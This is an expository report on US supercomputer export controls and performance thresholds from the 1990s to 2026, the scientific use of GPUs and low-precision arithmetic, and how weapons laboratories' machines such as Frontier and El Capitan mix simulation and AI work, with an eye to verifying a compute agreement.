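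Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, said that India's need to build its own computer "vindicates our policy". An official of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair a "horror story" for American business and for nonproliferation. Both had a point, because the refusals delayed India's weapons researchers and left them with less convenient machines, but they worked on computers that no American could inspect. The policy was also inconsistent, since US officials told The Washington Post that Digital Equipment had shipped a supercomputer to the Bangalore institute in 1996.

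### US computers in Russian weapons laboratories

In autumn 1995 two American manufacturers applied for licences to sell computers to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the laboratories that design Russia's nuclear weapons. Press reports identified the companies as IBM and Convex and said the computers were for monitoring pollution in groundwater and the atmosphere. Russia's atomic energy minister then asked for another, much faster Convex machine. He said it would help maintain the nuclear stockpile, while the other computers were for civilian work. The Commerce Department returned the applications without approving them because it had too little information about the intended use, according to Johnson's 1997 GAO testimony, *Export Controls*.

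Russia's nuclear laboratories still got American computers. In September 1996 Silicon Graphics shipped four machines to Chelyabinsk-70 without an individual licence. Silicon Graphics (1997) said the buyer had promised to use them to model water pollution and the atmosphere and to study nuclear power plant safety. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that each machine could perform 4.4 billion operations per second with all its processors installed. That was above the 1996 limit for weapons users but below the limit for civilian ones, so the sale was legal only if the buyer was a civilian.

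Under the 1996 rules, exporters themselves decided which kind of buyer they had. A Silicon Graphics vice president said the company had not known that Chelyabinsk-70 was a nuclear site, but a Commerce Department guide for exporters, published in 1995, had listed the site's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". In January 1997 the Russian minister announced that his scientists would use the computers to simulate nuclear explosions.

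IBM's Moscow subsidiary sold 17 computers to Arzamas-16 in 1996 and told headquarters that they were for oil-field research, according to Miller (1998). The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998, and a judge fined it $8.5 million (Bureau of Industry and Security, *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports*, 1998). Silicon Graphics later agreed to pay about $1.2 million over its own sale. Russia at first refused to return the IBM machines. In 1999 it moved 16 of them to a civilian computing centre in the same closed city, under an agreement described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

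Johnson estimated that Russian weapons laboratories had no computer above about 3,500 MTOPS before these purchases. Chelyabinsk-70 could have reached about 9,000 MTOPS by linking its new machines, and about 14,000 with the ministry's other purchases. The declared uses were plausible, because a laboratory with radioactive waste needs to model groundwater. But without a licence there were no logs, resident staff or inspections to show what else the machines were running. Johnson also asked how any safeguard plan could detect a switch from civilian to weapons work inside a weapons laboratory. The Indian weather centre had been much easier to safeguard, because weapons researchers were outsiders there and had to ask for access.

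### Checks after delivery

A Sun Microsystems computer also reached a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and went back to the United States in November 1997. That month Congress reduced exporters' discretion through the defence authorisation act for 1998, which required them to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. A later GAO review, *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, covered 938 such notifications.

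The law also required US officials to verify each of these computers after delivery. This soon became unmanageable, since officials had to visit machines around the world whether or not they had reason for suspicion. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress that about 700 checks were outstanding, many on machines too slow to need controls any longer. China had allowed no such visits before 1998, and the official testified that it still denied access to some advanced computers with possible military uses. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to repeal the requirements in 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

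Inspectors who visit a computer can confirm that it is still where the buyer said it would be, but to find out what it has calculated, they need the records that the safeguard plans required. The standard plan in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, which dates from after 2006, no longer put the exporter's staff on site. Instead, the buyer's own security staff approved users, inspected programs, kept logs for two years and had to admit US inspectors at short notice. This was cheaper and less intrusive but relied on the buyer to keep honest records. The Export Administration Regulations still required such plans for some buyers in August 2026.

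### Why clusters undermined the thresholds

The MTOPS figures came from a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which the United States used from 1991 to 2006. It estimated a computer's theoretical maximum number of operations per second from the design of its processors, and it counted operations on short numbers as well as long ones.

Ordinary chips soon exceeded the limits. The threshold for civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules. The GAO complained that the government was basing limits on which computers were already widely available, without working out which military uses it needed to prevent at each level.

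Even a well-chosen limit applied only to what the exporter sold as one computer, so a buyer could order many machines below the limit and link them with a cheap network, as India had done with the Param. A congressional committee found in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this with American computers. Clusters were poor at problems in which the processors constantly exchange data, but they could run large sets of separate simulations and, with suitable software, many bigger calculations. Between December 2000 and April 2001, the GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, all recommended dropping MTOPS, and the think tank argued that no other measure would work either.

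Officials considered counting processors or adding memory and network speed to the formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that every alternative was hard to define or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers. The United States and Japan settled on a simpler formula, and in December 2005 the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, accepted it.

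### Adjusted Peak Performance

The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. For a computer with *n* processors,

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

where *R* is a processor's peak rate in trillions of such operations per second and *W* is a weight. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT). Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers, have a weight of 0.9. All others have a weight of 0.3, because in practice they achieved a smaller share of their peak speed. Exports to Tier 3 countries needed a licence above 0.75 WT, which a machine with ordinary processors reached at 2.5 teraflop/s. Sandia's ASCI Red, with a peak of 3.2 teraflop/s in its final configuration, would have been slightly over the limit.

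The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through examples with AMD Opteron processors, each running at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completing two operations per cycle. One processor has an APP of 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. Exporters had to add up the processors only if special hardware connected them, such as the Cray XT3's own network. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 of these processors scores 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit. Standard networks such as Ethernet and InfiniBand did not count, so a cluster had the rating of its fastest single server. A cluster of four-processor servers scores 0.00624 WT, less than 1 percent of the limit.

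With this distinction, regulators stopped trying to control clusters. They acknowledged that they had set the 0.75 WT limit taking into account Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers. Licensing returned to a small number of specialised machines that US officials had a realistic chance of tracking, but a state could still assemble a great deal of computing power from parts that needed no licence.

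The 64-bit rule was also meant to make the measure more accurate by leaving out short numbers, which were of little use in the simulations that worried officials. Cheap processors had gained extra circuits for short numbers, mainly to handle sound and video, and these inflated their CTP ratings by as much as a factor of two. Under the rule, a processor without 64-bit arithmetic scored zero, no matter how fast it was. Nvidia's Blackwell chips would score 12 WT for their 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second and nothing for their 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A later US measure, Total Processing Performance, does count low-precision work.

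The guide ends with a hypothetical server whose ordinary four-processor chip passes arithmetic to a coprocessor with 64 small calculating engines. The server scores 0.0864 WT, with 89 percent coming from the coprocessor, which would now be called an accelerator. If the 64 engines worked in 32-bit numbers instead, the server's score would fall to 0.0096 WT.

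## Graphics chips and low-precision arithmetic enter science, 2008 to 2021

In 2006 Los Alamos and IBM began work on Roadrunner, a supercomputer much like the last example in that year's government guide to Adjusted Peak Performance. Its ordinary processors passed most of the arithmetic to accelerators. By 2018 accelerators supplied about 95 percent of the computing power in the leading American machines, mainly because they used less electricity per calculation. Chipmakers had developed accelerators largely for other markets, first video games and later AI.

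### Why accelerators used less power

Until about 2005, chip makers could lower the voltage as they shrank transistors, so processors became faster without using much more power. After that, the voltage could hardly fall further, and makers increased speed mainly by adding processor cores, each of which needed power.

Jaguar, the CPU-only machine that Oak Ridge used until 2012, drew 7 megawatts while running HPL, according to Bio-IT World's *The Tennessee Titan* (2012). Its replacement, Titan, had a GPU beside every CPU and ran ten times as fast on about 9 megawatts. Reaching that speed with Jaguar's CPUs would have taken 70 megawatts, and newer CPUs would probably still have needed more than 30. Jeff Nichols, who was in charge of computing at Oak Ridge, said in OLCF's *ORNL Supercomputer Named World's Most Powerful* (2012) that it was "not practical or affordable" to keep adding capacity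 with CPUs alone. (OLCF is the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the laboratory's largest machines.) The long-term goal was an exascale computer, one that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, on 20 megawatts or less. An exascale computer only as efficient as Titan would have needed about 500 megawatts.

A CPU core spends much of its energy on tasks other than arithmetic, such as decoding instructions, predicting which will come next and moving data. An accelerator uses less energy per calculation because it applies each instruction to many numbers at once and runs at a lower clock speed. This design suits simulations that repeat one calculation in millions of cells. Accelerated machines also keep CPUs, because accelerators are poorly suited to the parts of a program in which each step depends on the one before.

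### Roadrunner, Titan, Summit and Sierra

The table gives FP64 speeds in petaflop/s. Summit scored 122 on HPL at its debut, according to Newswise. The later figure used here comes from *Scaling Up Data Parallelism in Decentralized Deep Learning* (2025).

| Machine | Laboratory | Year | Accelerators | Peak | HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 | 12,960 IBM PowerXCell 8i | 1.4 | 1.03 |
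| Titan | Oak Ridge | 2012 | 18,688 Nvidia K20X | 27 | 17.6 |
| Summit | Oak Ridge | 2018 | 27,648 Nvidia V100 | 200 | 148.6 |
| Sierra | Livermore | 2018 | 17,280 Nvidia V100 | 125.6 | 94.6 |

Roadrunner was the first computer to sustain more than 1 petaflop/s. Its accelerator was a variant of the Cell processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. IBM had given this variant native double precision, which eWeek's *IBM Aims for a Petaflop* (2008) called essential to scientific applications. But PetaVision, a simulation of the brain's visual system that ran on Roadrunner, used only single precision (FP32), according to *Los Alamos Supercomputer Remains Fastest in World* (2008).

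Commercial parts kept the price of Roadrunner to about $120 million, but the software was harder to write. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner* reports that the first phase of the project, a cluster with CPUs and no accelerators, ran at 71 teraflop/s, less than a tenth of the final speed. Programmers therefore had to divide each program between two kinds of processor to gain much from the full machine. Before the laboratory began the last phase, the National Nuclear Security Administration and an independent team each examined whether the laboratory could adapt its weapons software.

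Titan's users spent two years preparing their codes. According to OLCF's *ORNL Debuts Titan Supercomputer* (2012), a reactor program that took 60 hours to simulate a fuel rod on Jaguar would take 13 on Titan. An atmosphere model with 14-kilometre cells would simulate between one and five years per day of computing, up from about three months. These are speedups of 4.6 for the reactor program and 4 to 20 for the atmosphere model, on a machine ten times as fast as Jaguar on HPL.

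Oak Ridge and Livermore acquired Summit and Sierra through a joint programme with Argonne National Laboratory. Both machines combined IBM CPUs with Nvidia V100 GPUs, but Summit was for open research and Sierra for nuclear weapons work. Summit had six GPUs per node and Sierra four. *The Design, Deployment, and Evaluation of the CORAL Pre-Exascale Systems* (2018) found that programs whose data fitted into GPU memory benefited most and might run better with more GPUs. For some others, the speed of the link between CPU and GPU mattered more.

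More than 17 teams and 78 contributors at Livermore spent over four years preparing codes with millions of lines for Sierra, according to *Lessons Learned from Porting LLNL Applications to Sierra* (Dawson 2019). Much of this work concerned loops, the parts of a program that repeat a calculation for every cell. A CPU core works through the cells in order, but a GPU updates thousands at once, which can cause errors. Suppose two cells each send one unit of mass to a neighbour that holds ten. If both updates read the value ten before either has written its result, each writes eleven, and the neighbour ends up with eleven units instead of twelve.

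In 2014, programmers began rewriting the loops in Ares, one of Livermore's physics codes, with a library called RAJA (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2019). They write the physics inside a loop once, and RAJA supplies the instructions for running it on a particular type of chip. The laboratory wanted to avoid rewriting its codes for every new machine because it now replaced its largest computers every few years. Sierra ran until October 2025, according to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*.

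TOP500 noted that GPUs provided more than 96 percent of Sierra's peak speed. Any agreement limiting the number of accelerators a country could own would therefore have restricted US stockpile simulation from 2018 onwards, unless it exempted that work.

### AI demand and the first matrix units

Before 2017, shorter numbers brought only modest gains in speed. By Mary's figures, Nvidia's P100 of 2016 performed 5 trillion operations per second in FP64, 10 trillion in FP32 and 20 trillion in FP16, so the speed doubled each time the length of the numbers halved. Scientists had used such gains for years. According to OLCF (2018), an Oak Ridge team switched part of a materials simulation from double to single precision in 2008, and that part ran twice as fast.

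By 2017 neural networks, which mainly need low-precision matrix multiplication, had become an important market for GPUs. That May, Nvidia announced the V100, with 640 tensor cores designed for such multiplication. In each cycle a tensor core processes four-by-four FP16 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. At about 1.5 billion cycles per second, the 640 cores together perform 125 trillion operations per second. In FP64 the same chip reaches 7.8 trillion, one-sixteenth as many, according to Nvidia (2018).

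Tensor cores can be small because they multiply numbers with few digits. A multiplier's circuit area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits it handles. FP64 has 53 significant binary digits and FP16 has 11, counting the leading 1 that neither format stores, so an FP64 multiplier needs about 23 times the area. Nvidia described the area and power that the tensor cores required as modest. Removing them from a scientific version of the chip would therefore have saved little, and the laboratories received AI hardware whether or not their simulations could use it. Summit could perform 0.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in FP64 and more than 3 × 10¹⁸ with its tensor cores.

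The 2006 export formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, did not count low-precision arithmetic. A V100 scores 0.3 × 7.8 = 2.3 WT and would score the same without its tensor cores. Yet low-precision operations now accounted for most of the chip's arithmetic capacity, and scientists were looking for ways to use them.

### Mixed-precision iterative refinement

Iterative refinement, a method older than GPUs, starts from a rough solution to a system of equations, measures how far off it is, and corrects it. In the 1960s James Wilkinson and other mathematicians used it to add digits to solutions that were already fairly accurate. In 2006 a group that included Jack Dongarra used it to save time instead, by doing most of the work in low precision and then recovering the lost digits.

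Suppose a program has to solve *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a dense matrix with *n* rows and *n* columns, *b* is a list of known values and *x* is the list of unknowns. The calculation has five steps:

1. Convert *A* to low precision and factor it into two triangular matrices, *L* and *U*, whose product is approximately *A*. This takes about ⅔*n*³ operations.
2. Use *L* and *U* to find a first estimate of *x*. Triangular systems are easy to solve, because one equation has a single unknown and each further equation adds only one more.
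3. Calculate the remaining error, *r* = *b* − *Ax*, in high precision with the original matrix.
4. Use the same *L* and *U* to solve for the correction that would remove this error, and add it to *x*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error is as small as an FP64 solution would leave it.

The low-precision factorisation accounts for nearly all the arithmetic. With a million unknowns, it takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, while one round of correction takes about 4 × 10¹², less than a hundred-thousandth as many.

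The equation 3*x* = 1 shows how corrections recover the lost digits. Suppose the computer can find reciprocals to only two digits. It stores 0.33 as the reciprocal of 3 and uses this value, which corresponds to *L* and *U*, for every correction.

| Estimate of *x* | Error, 1 − 3*x* | Correction, 0.33 × error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.0033 |
| 0.3333 | 0.0001 | 0.000033 |
| 0.333333 | 0.000001 | 0.00000033 |

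Each round adds two correct digits, even though the reciprocal stays at 0.33. The error shrinks by a factor of 100 because 3 × 0.33 differs from 1 by one part in 100. But the computer must calculate the error with more than two digits. In two-digit arithmetic, 3 × 0.3333 would round to 1.0, so the error would appear to be zero and the estimate would stay at 0.3333.

The method fails when the low-precision factors approximate the real matrix too poorly. For example, the equations *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.001*y* = 2.001 have the solution *x* = *y* = 1. Rounding to two digits turns 1.001 into 1.0, which makes the left-hand sides identical, and no correction can recover the lost information. Nearly degenerate matrices like this one are called ill-conditioned and have high condition numbers.

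As a rough rule, basic refinement works if the condition number multiplied by the rounding error of the low-precision format is well below 1. For FP16, with a rounding error of 0.0005, the condition number must be well below 2,000. For FP32, the limit is about 17 million. A diffusion problem with a condition number of 100 on a coarse grid could exceed the FP16 limit after three halvings of the grid spacing, since each halving can quadruple the condition number. FP16 also cannot represent numbers above about 65,000, so programs often have to rescale their matrices first.

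Dongarra and Luszczek explain that in 2017 Erin Carson and Nicholas Higham made refinement much less sensitive to ill-conditioning. Carson and Higham's version finds each correction with an iterative method called GMRES, which tries many directions and combines them to make the error as small as possible. The low-precision factors only have to guide this search, but if they are too inaccurate, GMRES can still take many rounds or stop making progress.

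According to *Mixed-precision iterative refinement for low-rank Lyapunov equations* (2025), solvers of this type gave FP64 accuracy up to four times as fast as an FP64 solver on the V100, and about three times as fast on its 2020 successor, the A100. Both speedups are well short of the 16-to-1 ratio in peak speed. If 80 percent of a program runs 16 times as fast and the rest runs at the same speed as before, the whole program runs only four times as fast.

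These gains apply to dense systems. Memory speed limits calculations on sparse systems, but shorter numbers can still help because the chip loads fewer bytes. Dongarra and Luszczek mention speedups on large machines in a mixed-precision benchmark for sparse matrices.

Iterative refinement became the basis of the HPL-MxP benchmark, originally called HPL-AI. A run is invalid if refinement takes more than 50 rounds. The rules also require matrices that the computer can factor safely without reordering the rows, which excludes the hardest cases. In 2020 Japan's Fugaku, which has only CPUs, became the first machine to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second on the benchmark, more than twice its HPL score at the time. The largest GPU machines have since far exceeded that speed.

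### Two results on Summit in 2018

Refinement and the later technique of emulated double precision both recover FP64 accuracy from low-precision work. Some scientific programs don't need FP64 accuracy. Two teams showed this on Summit in 2018 by exceeding one exaop (10¹⁸ operations per second in low or mixed precision).

Researchers from Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge and Nvidia trained a neural network to find extreme weather in the output of high-resolution climate simulations. The network performed segmentation, assigning every point on a map to a type of weather, such as a tropical cyclone, or to the background. This helps scientists count storms in simulations that produce far more maps than people could inspect. OLCF (2018) reported a peak training speed of 1.13 exaops and a sustained speed of 0.999 exaops, and called the network the first deep-learning application to pass an exaop. These figures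 don't measure how accurately the network labelled storms.

The project won a Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for achievement in supercomputing. *Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) describes how it became DeepCAM, a standard test for machines that run scientific AI. The project's speed of 1.13 exaops is no longer remarkable, since just over 500 of Nvidia's 2025 Blackwell chips have a higher combined FP16 peak. Researchers have also moved on to larger networks such as ORBIT-2.

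The weather project had a scientific purpose, but its computation was ordinary neural-network training. It would qualify for a science exemption based on the purpose of a computation, but not for one that excluded AI training.

The second team, led by Dan Jacobson and Wayne Joubert of Oak Ridge, used tensor cores to run CoMet, a program that contains no neural network. CoMet looks for combinations of genetic features that occur together in a population, since many traits and diseases depend on several genes at once. Its data are long lists in which each entry has two bits, representing variants of a gene. CoMet compares every pair of lists by counting how often each combination of bits occurs.

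Joubert (2019), in *Enabling Comparative Genomics at Exascale*, shows how the team turned this counting into matrix multiplication. Suppose an entry in one list has the bits 0 and 1, and the matching entry in another list has 1 and 1. The first contains one 0 and one 1, and the second contains no 0s and two 1s. Multiplying these counts gives the number of ways to pair the bits:

- 0 with 0: 1 × 0 = 0
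- 0 with 1: 1 × 2 = 2
- 1 with 0: 1 × 0 = 0
- 1 with 1: 1 × 2 = 2

CoMet stores the counts as FP16 numbers and adds their products in FP32. A single matrix multiplication does this for many pairs of lists at once. The program needs no refinement, because FP16 represents 0, 1 and 2 exactly and FP32 can add whole numbers exactly as long as the total stays below about 16.8 million. The results matched those of the older method bit for bit.

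Storing such small counts as 16-bit numbers wastes most of the bits, but the speed of the tensor cores more than made up for it. OLCF reported 1.88 exaops on 4,000 nodes at Summit's launch in June 2018, and CoMet reached 2.36 exaops on 4,560 nodes after further tuning. These operation counts somewhat overstate the improvement, since the older method needed fewer bits for the same comparison. Comparisons per second, a fairer measure, rose by a factor of 4.13 on the same machine. Joubert wrote the first version in two weeks and tuned it for another month, far less time than Livermore's teams needed to move whole physics codes to GPUs.

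CoMet also ran on real human genome data, with 81 million lists of 600,000 entries each, or about 3.3 quadrillion pairs of lists. The job took 3.3 hours on about two-thirds of Summit, and Joubert estimated that the fastest comparable program would have needed 15 years. During part of the record run, Summit drew an average of 11.45 megawatts, about 20 percent more than during HPL. It therefore passed 10¹⁸ operations per second on less than 20 megawatts, but only in low precision, whereas the exascale goal referred to FP64.

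CoMet shared the 2018 Gordon Bell Prize with the weather project. It matters for a compute agreement because nearly all its work is dense low-precision matrix multiplication, which is also the main operation in AI training. An inspector could not have concluded that Summit was training a neural network just from seeing its tensor cores running at high speed. In a 2019 talk published by the Krell Institute, Joubert noted that at least four of the six Gordon Bell finalists in 2018 had used tensor cores in some way.

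Later work has overtaken CoMet's record as well. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) reports that CoMet reached 6.71 exaops on 9,074 nodes of Frontier, almost three times its best rate on Summit. A newer genetic analysis described in *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) combines FP32, FP16 and FP8, with the precision set separately for each block of a matrix.

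## One machine for climate, materials, AI and weapons physics, 2022 to 2026

Frontier succeeded Summit at Oak Ridge and in 2022 became the first computer to reach one exaflop/s (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) in FP64, according to OLCF. El Capitan succeeded Sierra at Livermore and was the fastest computer on the TOP500 from November 2024 until June 2026. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built both machines, using AMD accelerators instead of Nvidia's. Frontier is used for open research and El Capitan mostly for classified weapons work, but they have much the same design, and researchers have trained neural networks on both.

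### Frontier, El Capitan and Tuolumne

Frontier has 9,408 nodes, each with one CPU and four MI250X GPUs, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). The CPU and GPUs have separate memories, so a program has to copy data whenever the calculation moves from one to the other. El Capitan's MI300A chips combine CPU and GPU cores around one shared memory. Hill writes that this removes redundant copies and simplifies programming, and that AMD considered the needs of the weapons laboratories' physics codes when designing the chip. Such codes benefit because only some of their steps suit a GPU.

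El Capitan had 11,136 nodes in December 2024, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Stewardship beats spectatorship*. Each node has four MI300A chips, for a total of 44,544. The machine cost $600 million. It scores 1.809 exaflop/s on HPL, while drawing about 30 megawatts, and 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP. The table gives AMD's peak rates for one chip and the total for all of them.

| Number format | One MI300A (trillion FLOP/s) | 44,544 chips (exaflop/s) |
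|---|---|---|
| FP64, without matrix units | 61.3 | 2.7 |
| FP64, with matrix units | 122.6 | 5.5 |
| FP16, with matrix units | 981 | 43.7 |
| FP8, with matrix units | 1,961 | 87.4 |

An MI300A is almost exactly as fast in FP16 as an H100, the Nvidia chip often used as a unit of AI computing, so El Capitan is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. On paper, this makes the main computer of the US weapons program a large AI cluster too.

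The laboratories took a risk when they chose AMD in 2019. The company had almost no share of the data-centre GPU market, its compiler was new, and no production supercomputer had used a combined CPU and GPU chip. Sandia's programmers tested their codes on three small systems in turn, the second of which used the same chip model as Frontier. At first the codes kept crashing the compiler, and for long periods AMD sent new software almost every week.

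The work of moving to GPUs for Sierra made this second move much easier, because Livermore's programmers had already rewritten their loops with the RAJA library. According to Hill, moving the physics code Ares to the last test system took about one-twelfth as many months of work as moving it to Sierra, and moving the neutron code Ardra took one forty-first as many. A weapons laboratory that has adapted its codes in this way can change chip suppliers with fairly little work, so a restriction on one company's chips would delay it less than it would have ten years earlier.

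Tuolumne, a smaller machine for unclassified work, has the same chips as El Capitan, about a tenth as many of them, and a peak of 288 petaflop/s. According to ScienceBlog, its uses include AI-assisted fusion research, earthquake modelling and drug discovery. The design is also on sale to private buyers. The Italian energy company Eni runs HPC7, which has the same HPE architecture and AMD chips. Its HPL score is nearly a third of El Capitan's, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). A science exemption for machines of El Capitan's type would also cover HPC7.

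### Four runs on shared hardware

The table shows one run of each kind of work that these machines do.

| Work | Machine | Size of the run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global atmosphere model (E3SM) | Frontier | 8,192 nodes | Slightly more than one simulated year per day, with a grid spacing of 3.25 km |
| Electrons in a magnesium alloy | Frontier | 8,000 nodes | 619,124 electrons, at 660 petaflop/s |
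| Language model | Frontier | 4,096 GPUs | 3.5 billion weights, trained on about 800 billion tokens |
| Shocked tin surface | El Capitan | 2,048 nodes | 139 billion cells |

Sambit Das and colleagues won the 2023 Gordon Bell Prize for the alloy calculation. It models how electrons are arranged around a metal's atoms, which helps to explain why some alloys bend and others crack. Much of the arithmetic is dense matrix multiplication, which is also characteristic of AI. The run therefore reached 43 percent of the FP64 peak of the nodes it used, whereas Frontier as a whole reaches less than 1 percent of its peak on the sparse equations of HPCG. The program also saved time by doing some steps in lower precision. It used a neural network to describe how electrons affect one another, which the team had trained on more exact calculations for small systems.

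Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a language model on Frontier, mostly in December 2024. They were testing whether a network could repeat some of its layers to do more computation before it answers. The training text was general and included web pages, code and mathematics. The computation was not specific to physics or biology, but it was open research on a government science machine, and many definitions of scientific computing would include it.

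Frontier could in principle train much larger models. In 2023 Sajal Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge tested how fast it could train a network with a trillion weights. In short runs on 3,072 GPUs, they reached 32 percent of the chips' peak speed. They estimated that training such a network on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the whole machine could sustain 32 percent of its FP16 peak of about 14 exaflop/s, the job would take roughly ten months, and Oak Ridge would have to turn away nearly all other users during that time.

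The tin run is one of the few weapons-related calculations on El Capitan that Livermore has described in public. It follows a shock wave into a tin surface and shows small bubbles collapsing under it. By using tin, scientists can publish work on shocked metals without revealing anything about a warhead. The run used under a fifth of the machine. Hill also describes a 250-billion-cell run, on the same number of nodes, in which a tin particle hits a tin surface at very high speed.

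Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says El Capitan's classified work includes two warheads under development, the W87-1 and the W93, as well as the upkeep of the ageing stockpile. Rob Neely, who directs Livermore's weapons simulation, told Nextgov that the machine would let scientists include manufacturing imperfections and "abnormal and hostile environments" in their models. Each of these adds uncertain inputs and so requires more runs. The largest fluid-mixing simulation that fitted on Sierra needs only 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes, so El Capitan could run five at once, each with slightly different inputs.

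### How the laboratories divide machine time

Researchers apply for time on Frontier much as they would for a grant. The INCITE programme has long awarded about 60 percent of the time on the Energy Department's leading open machines. Researchers at universities, laboratories or companies anywhere in the world may apply, as long as they publish their results. Scientists in the field judge the research case, and computing staff check whether the applicants' code can use a machine of this size. The department awards another share for its own priorities, and the director of the computing centre awards the rest.

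A successful project receives a budget of node-hours (one node used for one hour). Its members submit jobs to a queue, and scheduling software starts each job when enough nodes are free. Jobs on Frontier usually have to end within 12 hours, so a long calculation saves its state at intervals and continues in a later job. Geiping's team trained its model in 21 such segments. The centre's records therefore include every project's approved purpose, number of nodes and hours, but they do not directly show whether a job did what the proposal described.

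El Capitan's users are the three weapons laboratories, whose managers prioritize projects by their importance to the weapons program. Some jobs take nearly the whole machine. In the early access period, which began in January 2025, teams ran jobs on 1,000, 4,000 and even 11,000 nodes. El Capitan's scheduler, Flux, lets a job act as its own scheduler and divide its nodes among many smaller tasks. A single job in the main queue could therefore run thousands of simulations and train a neural network on their results.

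The laboratories separate classified and open work by machine. El Capitan stands in an area where visitors normally have to give up their phones. ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* has photographs from January 2025, when Livermore opened the area to reporters just before the classified work began. Because Tuolumne has the same chips as El Capitan, scientists can develop methods on Tuolumne and then use them on El Capitan, but classified data stay on the classified side. Frontier is an open machine with a lower level of protection, but it is still allowed to hold export-controlled programs and data, so foreign inspectors might not be able to look at everything on it.

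Because the machines are separate, the United States could open Frontier and Tuolumne to some form of inspection under a compute agreement without exposing weapons secrets. But it would have to keep the third and largest machine closed, and AI training could move there.

### Neural networks inside the simulations

The weapons laboratories treat AI as part of their simulation work. Hill gives "AI training" and measuring uncertainty as reasons for running large sets of simulations on El Capitan.

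The usual tool is a surrogate model, a neural network that approximates a slow simulation or part of one. Scientists run the original simulation many times with different inputs, train the network to predict the results, and test it on runs they left out of the training. If its errors are small enough, they use it wherever they need a quick answer. If a study of uncertain inputs calls for tens of thousands of runs, a surrogate trained on a few thousand could estimate the rest in minutes. Scientists could then check the most important cases with the full simulation.

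A network can also replace one calculation inside a code, as Livermore's HERMIT does in simulations of fusion capsules. HERMIT estimates how very hot matter absorbs and emits radiation. Without it, the code would have to track the populations of many atomic energy levels in a large number of cells at every step. The rest of the simulation still uses conventional physics calculations in FP64. Such a network runs in short bursts between other calculations, and the MI300A's shared memory makes this easier.

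Livermore's ICECap project connects these uses in a loop that is meant to automate millions of simulations and find better fusion designs. In Hill's description, it works roughly as follows:

1. The physics code MARBL simulates a batch of capsule designs, with HERMIT speeding up the work. Variations of each design show how much its energy yield depends on small imperfections.
2. A second code, HYDRA, tests promising designs in more detail. It includes the hohlraum, the small metal container that turns laser light into X-rays around the capsule.
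3. A machine-learning program compares the results of both codes and chooses the designs to try next.
4. The project sends a new batch to El Capitan, and the loop starts again.

Fusion research of this kind is partly open, but the same loop could search for any design that a code can simulate, including warheads. The loop also makes it hard to separate simulation from AI, because most of the computing time may go to physics while a learning program selects which simulations to run.

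Surrogates have limits that matter particularly for weapons. A network tends to be accurate for inputs similar to its training data but can be badly wrong elsewhere, with no sign of failure. It may not conserve energy or mass unless its designers enforce this, and its errors can build up from step to step inside a simulation. A surrogate trained on a simulation also inherits that simulation's errors, so it adds no new evidence about how a weapon would behave. For certification, the laboratories would still have to rely on the full codes and the archive of nuclear tests.

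An agreement that exempted stockpile simulation but prohibited AI on the exempt machines would therefore conflict with current practice. Removing HERMIT would slow the fusion codes. Allowing small embedded networks would be easier, since they need far less computing than a large language model. Training data pose another problem, because a laboratory could produce them in simulations that everyone agrees are scientific, then train a network somewhere else. Oak Ridge encourages this on its own machines, where partners can write data from Frontier to a shared file system and train on the new Lux computer.

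The laboratories use language models as well. Livermore's plans for El Capitan include AI assistants trained on classified data. Commercial models aren't trained on the secret literature on warheads, and a laboratory can't send that literature to a company's data centre, so it has to do any such training on its own classified machines. Adapting an existing model usually takes a small fraction of the computing used to train the original. Programming is one practical use, though Livermore's staff are cautious about it. In the laboratory's report on a 2025 conference, Livermore researcher Harshitha Menon said that language models are "incredible at generating code", but that nobody knows whether they understand concepts such as parallelism and correctness.

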